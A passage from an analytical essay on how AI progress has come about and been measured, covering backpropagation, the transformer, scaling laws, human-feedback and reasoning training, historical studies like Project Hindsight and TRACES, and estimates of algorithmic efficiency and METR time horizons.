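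Backpropagation answers this with the chain rule of calculus. Let *y*₁ to *y*ₙ be the outputs of the layers, *E* the error at the end, and *w* a connection strength in layer *k*. Then

∂*E*/∂*w* = ∂*E*/∂*y*ₙ × ∂*y*ₙ/∂*y*ₙ₋₁ × … × ∂*y*ₖ₊₁/∂*y*ₖ × ∂*y*ₖ/∂*w*

A program that starts at the output and works backwards can reuse the products it calculates for one layer in the layer before it. This lets it find the right correction for every connection with about as much computation as running the network once more. Otherwise, it would have to adjust each connection separately and rerun the network each time.

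Histories of the field give different dates for backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning researcher who has often disputed who deserves credit, names Seppo Linnainmaa in his timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Linnainmaa described the efficient method in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and he did not refer to neural networks. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) credits Paul Werbos in 1974 in its list of milestones, and Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates the first application to neural networks to 1981. The method became well known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Someone counting breakthroughs could count this as one great idea in 1970 or as a series of modest ones between 1970 and 1986.

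Little came of backpropagation at first, partly because computers were slow and partly because researchers had a better technique, the support vector machine. Hinton recalled that it beat backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, a task that had been one of backpropagation's showpieces. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recounts that most machine learning researchers then lost interest in backpropagation, while psychologists kept working on it.

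Deep networks also had a fault that more computing power would not have removed. The formula above multiplies one factor per layer. Early networks passed each signal through an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most a quarter, so across ten layers these slopes alone could shrink a correction about a millionfold, and the early layers hardly learned. One remedy, which needed no faster chip, was to replace the curve with a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Kunihiko Fukushima had used that function in 1969, but researchers did not widely adopt it for deep networks until around 2011.

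In 2006 Hinton and colleagues found another way round the fault, by training the layers one at a time before training the whole network. According to *Moving boundaries*, the technique was crucial in convincing the community that training very deep networks was possible. Developers later dropped it, and nothing of it remains in most current systems, so tracing the origin of each component in a modern LLM would not reveal it.

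The turning point came in 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters. It failed to include the right label among its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its basic design went back to Fukushima's work around 1980 and to a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained by backpropagation in 1989 to read postal codes. The newer ingredients were 1.2 million labelled photographs, two graphics chips designed for video games, and some small improvements to training. The jump in accuracy surprised most of the field, but no single component of the network was both new and large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes deep learning's revival to data, hardware and algorithms together, which fairly describes this result.

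### The transformer as a test case

The transformer of 2017 is harder to classify. It grew out of machine translation. In 2014 the leading neural translators were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. They compressed the whole sentence into that summary before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at all the original words while it produced each new one, giving more weight to the relevant ones. This technique became known as attention.

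In a transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its query *q*, key *k* and value *v*. It scores how relevant word *j* is to word *i* by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists. The new representation of word *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by *a*ᵢⱼ. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*, they get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A recurrent network must finish with one word before it starts the next. A transformer in training can process every word at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The price is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

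The transformer's test results support the view that it was a sudden step. Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues, most of them at Google, tested it on English-to-German translation, using a standard score for overlap with human translations. The best earlier systems, which combined several networks, scored about 26.4. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with less than a twentieth of their training computation, and about a third of that used by the best comparable single network. The larger transformer scored 28.4. This may be a large enough effect on what given resources can achieve to meet that part of the strict definition of a breakthrough, but the transformer must also have been more than a routine extension.

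Google researchers built the transformer in 2017 from recently developed parts. Attention was three years old, and by 2016 researchers had used it to relate the words of a single text to one another. The shortcuts that carry signals past each layer dated from 2015, and the method of keeping those signals in a steady range from 2016. The problem was also familiar. Groups at DeepMind and Facebook were trying to eliminate word-by-word processing at the same time, using the convolutions common in image recognition. The bold part of the Google design was to remove recurrence and rely on attention alone to relate words to one another. The transformer looks like an enormous step from the plain layered networks of the 1980s, but a much smaller one from a 2016 recurrent translator that already used attention.

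Some people also credit the transformer with making progress predictable, on the grounds that nobody had found a scaling law for language models before it. That is wrong. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published error measurements for several kinds of network, including recurrent language models. They found that error falls as a power of the amount of training data *m*:

error ≈ *α* × *m*^(−*β*)

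For language models that predict whole words, the exponent *β* was about 0.07, so doubling the data cut the error by roughly 5%. The paper reporting this result came out six months after the transformer paper, but its language models were of the older type, so the steady improvement with scale did not come from the transformer design.

The transformer's design did improve those returns. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that recurrent networks predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where a model has to use more distant context. More recent recurrent designs have come close to transformers of similar size, at least in small models. Researchers might therefore have reached capable LLMs without the transformer, though probably later, and those recurrent designs also needed new ideas.

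The transformer was a moderately large step towards solving a problem that several groups had already stated. A well-informed researcher in 2016 could have predicted that somebody would find a way to process text in parallel, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that the same design would also become the dominant method in image recognition and protein folding.

### From scaling to agents

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, with nearly the same design. The main obstacles to this growth were money and the confidence to spend it, and scaling laws provided some of that confidence. According to the news site Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. This division leaves out a good deal, since two important changes in training reached users during his age of scaling.

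One was training on human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which of two behaviours they preferred. They trained a second network to give each behaviour a score *r*, such that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

and then trained the first network to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The formula comes from a 1952 method for ranking by paired comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The delay of five years had less to do with the idea than with the lack of a language model good enough to be worth correcting, and with the cost of paying people to judge its answers.

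The other change was reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. It uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. The basic algorithms date from the early 1990s or before. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large models did better on arithmetic when their prompts contained worked examples, and other researchers that year trained models on the models' own successful solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the method. By rewarding little more than correct final answers, its researchers raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right before the training starts, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, so it would probably have failed with the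 language models of 2018, however much anyone had spent on it.

Tool-using agents are LLMs that run programs, read the results and choose their next action in a loop. The idea goes back at least to the late 1960s, when engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot that made plans and carried them out. Early LLM agents, in 2023, tended to get stuck. In a simple model of this problem, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step it finishes a fifty-step task 8% of the time, and at 99% it does so 61% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how small improvements can make a useless system useful without a new idea.

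| Step | Main precursors | From idea to wide use | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Chain rule; control theory of the 1960s | About 40 years, from 1970 | Hardware, data, small fixes and a better rival |
| Deep image recognition | Networks of 1980 and 1989 | 23 years, from 1989 to 2012 | Labelled photographs and hardware |
| Attention | Recurrent translation networks | Two years, from 2014 to Google's translation service | The idea |
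| Transformer | Attention and new ways to stabilise deep networks | One to two years, from 2017 | The idea, which pays off on parallel chips |
| Scaling by formula | Error measurements on recurrent networks | About three years, from 2017 | Money and confidence |
| Human feedback | Ranking formula of 1952; robot experiments of 2017 | Five years, from 2017 | Weak language models and the cost of human judges |
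| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning; worked solutions in 2022 | Two years from 2022, over thirty from the first algorithms | Weak language models |
| Tool-using agents | Planning robots; web-browsing LLMs of 2021 | About four years from 2021, over fifty from the robots | Unreliable models |

The idea itself was the main obstacle in only two of the eight rows. The delays also seem to get shorter, but this is partly because an idea from 2015 that will take thirty years to become useful cannot appear in the table yet. This is a reason to be cautious about using such a list to predict when the next big idea will come, as the blogger Scott Alexander has done.

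### Hardware first, and Sutton's lesson

Kaufman's *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) reports a July 2017 conversation with an anonymous researcher at a large industrial laboratory, who thought that hardware and data almost entirely determined the pace of machine learning. The researcher believed that if people in the mid-1950s had had 2017's hardware and data, they would have reached roughly that year's state of the art within ten to twenty years.

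The researcher gave backpropagation as one example and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as another. Go seemed to move from ten years away to solved within a couple of years. The researcher thought it would have taken nearly ten years on academic budgets, but a company saw promising results and assigned far more engineers and hardware to the project than anyone had before. On this account, trying to steer the field more than a few years ahead also makes little sense, because easy discoveries build up in a neglected area as hardware improves, and the area then quickly catches up. Kaufman thought that much depended on what fraction of the best research directions people pursue, because a neglected area can stay neglected if that fraction is small.

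The first two rows of the table mostly support the hardware-first account. The function that Fukushima used in 1969 seems to count against it, since researchers could have tested it on the computers of the 1980s. A defender could reply that with modern chips they would have tried hundreds of such functions in a week. On this reading, ideas still matter, but the account implies that researchers will find them easily once they can run many experiments, so a forecaster should extrapolate compute and assume that the ideas will follow. Nobody can test what researchers in the 1950s would have done with modern chips. The account also covers only what existed in July 2017, a month after the transformer paper appeared. The later LLMs needed an enormous body of text that no laboratory of the 1950s could have obtained, because people wrote much of it on the Web, for reasons that had nothing to do with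 AI.

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective by a large margin, because the cost of computation falls exponentially. He argued that researchers on projects lasting a few years treat the available computing power as fixed, so they try to get ahead by programming in human knowledge. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and when far more computation becomes available, somebody overtakes their design with a simpler method that uses it.

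He gives examples from four areas. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat systems programmed with knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

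Sutton's essay says that "breakthrough progress eventually arrives by an opposing approach" after the favoured one has stalled, although it is often read as saying that AI needs no new ideas. His account helps in forecasting the general kind of solution, which will probably involve more search or more learning. It is much less help in forecasting the particular method or its date. For example, his lesson fits both the statistical models that won at speech recognition in the 1970s and the deep learning that later beat them. His history also suggests that practitioners had poor foresight, since in each area many of the specialists were committed to the approach that lost.

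The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, published the week after Sutton's essay. He connected the essay with a fashion among newcomers to AI for favoring learning networks and massive computing power over specially designed structures. Sutton's own account of vision leaves room for a compromise. He admitted that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image. People designed them this way because they knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. The transformer has less of this knowledge built in, but people still designed it.

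### Whether inventors can get there by small changes

Neither account explains much about where new designs come from. People who expect a breakthrough argue that inventing something differs from training a neural network, which is a continuous search. A program changes billions of parameters slightly, checks whether the error has fallen and repeats, and every version along the way is a working network. Evolution is similar, in that small genetic changes connect very different animals through intermediate forms that could all survive. But nobody arrived at the aeroplane by improving carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT, because the designs in between would have been useless. On this view, if technology advances by discrete jumps, AGI will come from some line of research that is out of favour today rather than from adjusting LLMs, and the path to it will look continuous only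 in retrospect.

A technology can also progress steadily without such a path if many small improvements add up. Hobbyists competing to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the time by a factor of fifteen with 21 innovations, each of which made training about 14% faster on average. Developers of the largest models have even more to adjust, including the training data and the chips.

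These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about designs and the other is about performance. Horse breeding contributed nothing to the car, yet early cars were only slightly better than horses. A new type of machine usually starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it when it becomes marginally better. Overall performance then rises fairly smoothly, even though the design has changed completely. People did improve the aeroplane's predecessors step by step, but these were kites, gliders and light petrol engines, which a carriage maker would not have been following.

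AI has changed its basic design at least twice. Deep learning displaced hand-designed vision systems from 2012, and neural translation displaced elaborate statistical systems between 2014 and 2016. Both replacements came from research that most specialists had dismissed. But neural networks trained by backpropagation have now kept their lead for over a decade, and the transformer replaced a closely related design. Even if the discrete-search argument is right about where AGI will come from, someone may already be working on an early form of it.

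### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to settle a similar dispute by counting. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), its final report, covers twenty weapon systems and other military equipment, from missiles and sea mines to a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists looked for science and technology in each system that its predecessor had not used. They traced each item back to events, their term for the appearance of a new idea and the work that tested it. They looked only at the period after the Second World War and spent about three months on each system.

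In a 1967 article in the journal *Science*, the project's leaders classed 91% of the 710 documented events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from basic research without a practical aim. The final report describes a typical advanced system as the result of a hundred or more advances, each fairly insignificant alone. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. These findings largely fit the incremental path.

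The findings angered many scientists, and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites for computer memory, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying reactive chemicals by trapping them in a frozen gas. Its researchers traced the key events behind these innovations as far back as the 1850s. They classed about 70% of the events as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, about 20% as research with a practical mission, and the rest as development. They concluded that all five innovations originated in nonmission research.

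Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the periods they covered. In the TRACES cases, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Hindsight looked back roughly twenty years, so it would have missed most nonmission events. But the difference in period cannot explain all of the disagreement. If TRACES had ignored everything more than twenty years before each innovation, and if all the development work fell within those years, 21 nonmission, about 12 mission-oriented and 10 development events would remain out of every 100. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to a little under half, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

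The remaining gap comes from what the researchers chose to study and how they classified it. Hindsight compared weapons with their predecessors, so it left out everything the two had in common, while TRACES looked at new products. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without detailed rules. Hindsight counted every event equally, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as a better torpedo seal. Each agency also reached a conclusion that suited its budget. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis in advance. But Lane overstates Hindsight's objectivity, because its rules made a small role for basic research likely from the start.

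People who argue about AI make the same choices, usually without saying so. Someone who follows Hindsight's rules and compares GPT-3 with the LLMs of 2026 will count human feedback, reasoning training, tool use and many efficiency improvements, nearly all of which were attempts to fix a known shortcoming. Someone who follows the TRACES rules and starts in 1943 will count a theory of neurons, Linnainmaa's study of rounding errors and Hopfield's physics, none of which was an attempt to build a chatbot. Both counts can be accurate. Which is the better guide to AGI depends on whether AGI will be an improved LLM or a new kind of system, and counting past events can't settle that.

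If AGI needs a breakthrough, the idea behind it may already be in print. TRACES found that nonmission research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovations it led to. Backpropagation had an even longer delay. These delays weaken the common inference that needing a breakthrough means waiting for someone to have the idea.

Hindsight also shows that developers can wrongly believe they already have the knowledge they need. Work on at least three of the systems it studied, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, began only after assurances that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. Those assurances were wrong, and about 41% of the events behind the Lance came after its development had started. The designers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience, as AI developers might if they believe that only engineering remains. All three systems still went into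 service because engineers found the missing knowledge during development. But the Defense Department selected equipment that had been built, so its figures cannot show how often a project stalls because nobody finds the missing idea.

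## What measurements of AI progress show

Researchers have tried to measure how much each past idea contributed to progress in language models, rather than just count the ideas. They estimate how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance and how quickly that amount has fallen. Their estimates differ widely, and they disagree about whether most of the reduction came from a few changes or many.

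### Dividing progress between compute and ideas

Forecasters combine extra compute and better methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is the physical compute used to train a model, and *A* is the efficiency of the training methods relative to a starting year. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the factors multiply, analysts use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Compute's share is log 5 / log 15, or about 59%. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows thirtyfold and compute's share falls to log 5 / log 30, or about 47%, so doubling the efficiency estimate changes which factor contributed more.

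Analysts cannot directly measure how much new methods have improved AI models, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that other inputs do not explain. In AI, the remainder includes everything except compute, such as better training data and any errors in the compute figures. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress".

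### How fast efficiency has grown

In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published image-recognition networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months.

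For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for predicting standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law for the prediction error *L*:

*L* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. They then let *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if better methods made every model larger and its data more plentiful, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the scores. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this makes better methods worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which gives it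 about 58% of the total in logarithms. A second way of dividing the credit gave compute between 60% and 95%.

Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a saving close to 22,000-fold. Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer data, and the central estimate is still about threefold a year, but the interval now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the study treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given date. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

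Tests of text prediction also say little about the reasoning and programming that people now want from models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models solve nearly everything in them. The researchers put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

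score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*q* − *d*)))

where *q* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* says how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a program can find the values of *q*, *d* and *s* that best reproduce all the scores. An old model and a new one can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

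One estimate separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute by using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. Within a family, capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models generally, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The three families separately gave figures of five, four and twenty, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. If compute grows fivefold a year, it could therefore account for anything from 29% to 100% of progress.

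MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had successively reached it with the least compute. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implied about sixtyfold. For the following year the author expected twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

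Each of these lines runs through only a few models, so one unusual pair can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Catch-up progress measures how little compute developers need to match a capability level that others have already reached. Unlike the first developers to reach that level, later ones can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that is already there, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. But distillation alone does not produce a model better than the best existing one, so a forecaster who applied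 a catch-up rate to the frontier would expect AGI too soon.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Compute's share if compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Learning to predict text, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64×, as recalculated | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | About 6× | 1× to 50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | About 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |
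| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the next year | 28% to 37% |

The agreement among the low estimates, which reassures some writers, is weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares the 2024 estimate with Dario Amodei's figure of about fourfold a year and a study of falling prices that found about threefold. But Amodei's figure is only a guess, and the price study covers the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

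### Whether a few changes account for most of the gain

The higher rates are hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the newer methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data may explain much of the gap, since developers now filter their text heavily, add text written by other models and spend billions of dollars on data. The gap may also arise because some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses.

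In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation by training old and new designs. They began with a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the changes overlapped, the modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain stayed below a hundredfold, far short of 22,000.

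The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they lowered the target error. By contrast, a transformer without the post-2017 improvements lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose an old method's error falls with compute as *C*^(−α) and a new method's falls faster, as *C*^(−β). The saving from switching then depends on how much compute the old method would have used:

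saving ∝ *C*^(1 − α/β)

If α is three-quarters of β, the saving grows as the fourth root of compute, so a ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving from the same idea by ten. With compute growing fivefold a year, an analyst who relied on *E* = *C* × *A* would record an efficiency gain of about 50% a year even if nobody had had a new idea since the switch. The formula treats *A* as depending only on the date, but *A* also depends on *C*.

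The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word, a design called a mixture of experts. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so measured against them it doesn't grow.

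Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that modern methods were 3,360 times as efficient as LSTMs. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it, accounts for another factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, both scale-dependent, make up 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone makes up 72%.

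If this is right, most of the many improvements to language models hardly mattered. Anyone who expects the efficiency trend to continue would then be assuming either that another change as valuable as the transformer will come or that compute will keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend on finding fundamentally new designs. These would also be hard to recognise, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available compute allows. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would have little effect until developers had built more computers.

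But the evidence for this account is thin. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying the results to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations means extrapolating more than a hundred thousand times beyond the measured range. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed only sevenfold, with an interval from 3 to 46, although its method largely assumed that such reductions do not depend on scale.

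Using LSTMs as the baseline also makes the step look larger, because a plain LSTM lacks the attention that recurrent translation models were already using by 2016. Chinchilla scaling is hardly the kind of idea people mean when they say AGI needs breakthroughs. It corrected an earlier formula for how large a model should be, and nobody knows how many developers had followed it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead attributes most efficiency gains to the combined effect of many incremental changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs like the transformer. It cites earlier work for this and includes no new experiments. The two views may differ partly because they concern different scales. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the transformer stands out much less from other improvements, and it dominates only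 when they extrapolate to large compute budgets.

### Large jumps in other technologies

If AI depended on a few great ideas, one might expect its performance to jump when they arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for such jumps throughout the history of technology. It measures each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Reaching 800 five years later would be 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

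AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a study of 38 technological trends in about 21 areas, which started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years' progress or more. Only ten events produced jumps of a century or more from an earlier trend clear enough to make them convincing. These larger jumps appeared in 32% of the trends and made up 1.4% of the new data points. Because the researchers had looked for technologies likely to have jumped, they regard their figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies (24%).

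The atomic bomb was the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Other large jumps include the first transatlantic telegraph and the Pyramid of Djoser.

Digital technology seems to have advanced more steadily. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015, or in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet did not produce such a jump in image recognition either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

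The kind of measure also matters. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, but in none of the 6 that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Designers can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. An index that combines many AI benchmarks is more like a measure of how well a product does its job. This evidence therefore suggests that such an index would be fairly smooth whether the underlying advances were gradual or sudden, although six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion.

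### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled and regularly updated version of the scale in the *Rosetta Stone* study. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in 2025. The best score had been rising by about 0.55 a year, which is close to the difference between GPT-4.5's score and GPT-5's.

A single number hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test of identifying places from pictures, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The size of a point is also a matter of convention. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 doesn't really add the same amount of intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Equal steps on the ECI represent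 equal changes in the odds of success, but those steps may not take equal effort or have equal effects on the world. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't show that progress is steady by either measure.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It asks skilled people to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then finds how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

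P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β says how quickly success falls off. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because a task with *t* = *h* has an even chance of success. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Globaia, an educational website, reports horizons from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test the best models properly, so this measure can't show whether progress sped up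 or slowed later in 2026. Globaia also reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. A rise of 0.55 in capability, roughly a year's progress, corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months. This agreement gives some confidence in the measures, but they cover many of the same models and both lean towards tasks whose answers a program can check, so both could miss a weakness in messier work.

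### The change of pace in 2024

Progress on both measures sped up during 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's trend sped up by about 40% in October 2024. The obvious possible cause is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models that September. If so, one new method sped up progress across the whole field.

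The ECI began to rise faster about five months before anyone could use a reasoning model, so the dates don't quite match. But the exact month is uncertain, because the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a single bend, and this kind of fit can place the bend too early when a few high scores arrive soon after it. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they tested it on artificial data that had none. The real data showed a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for declaring one.

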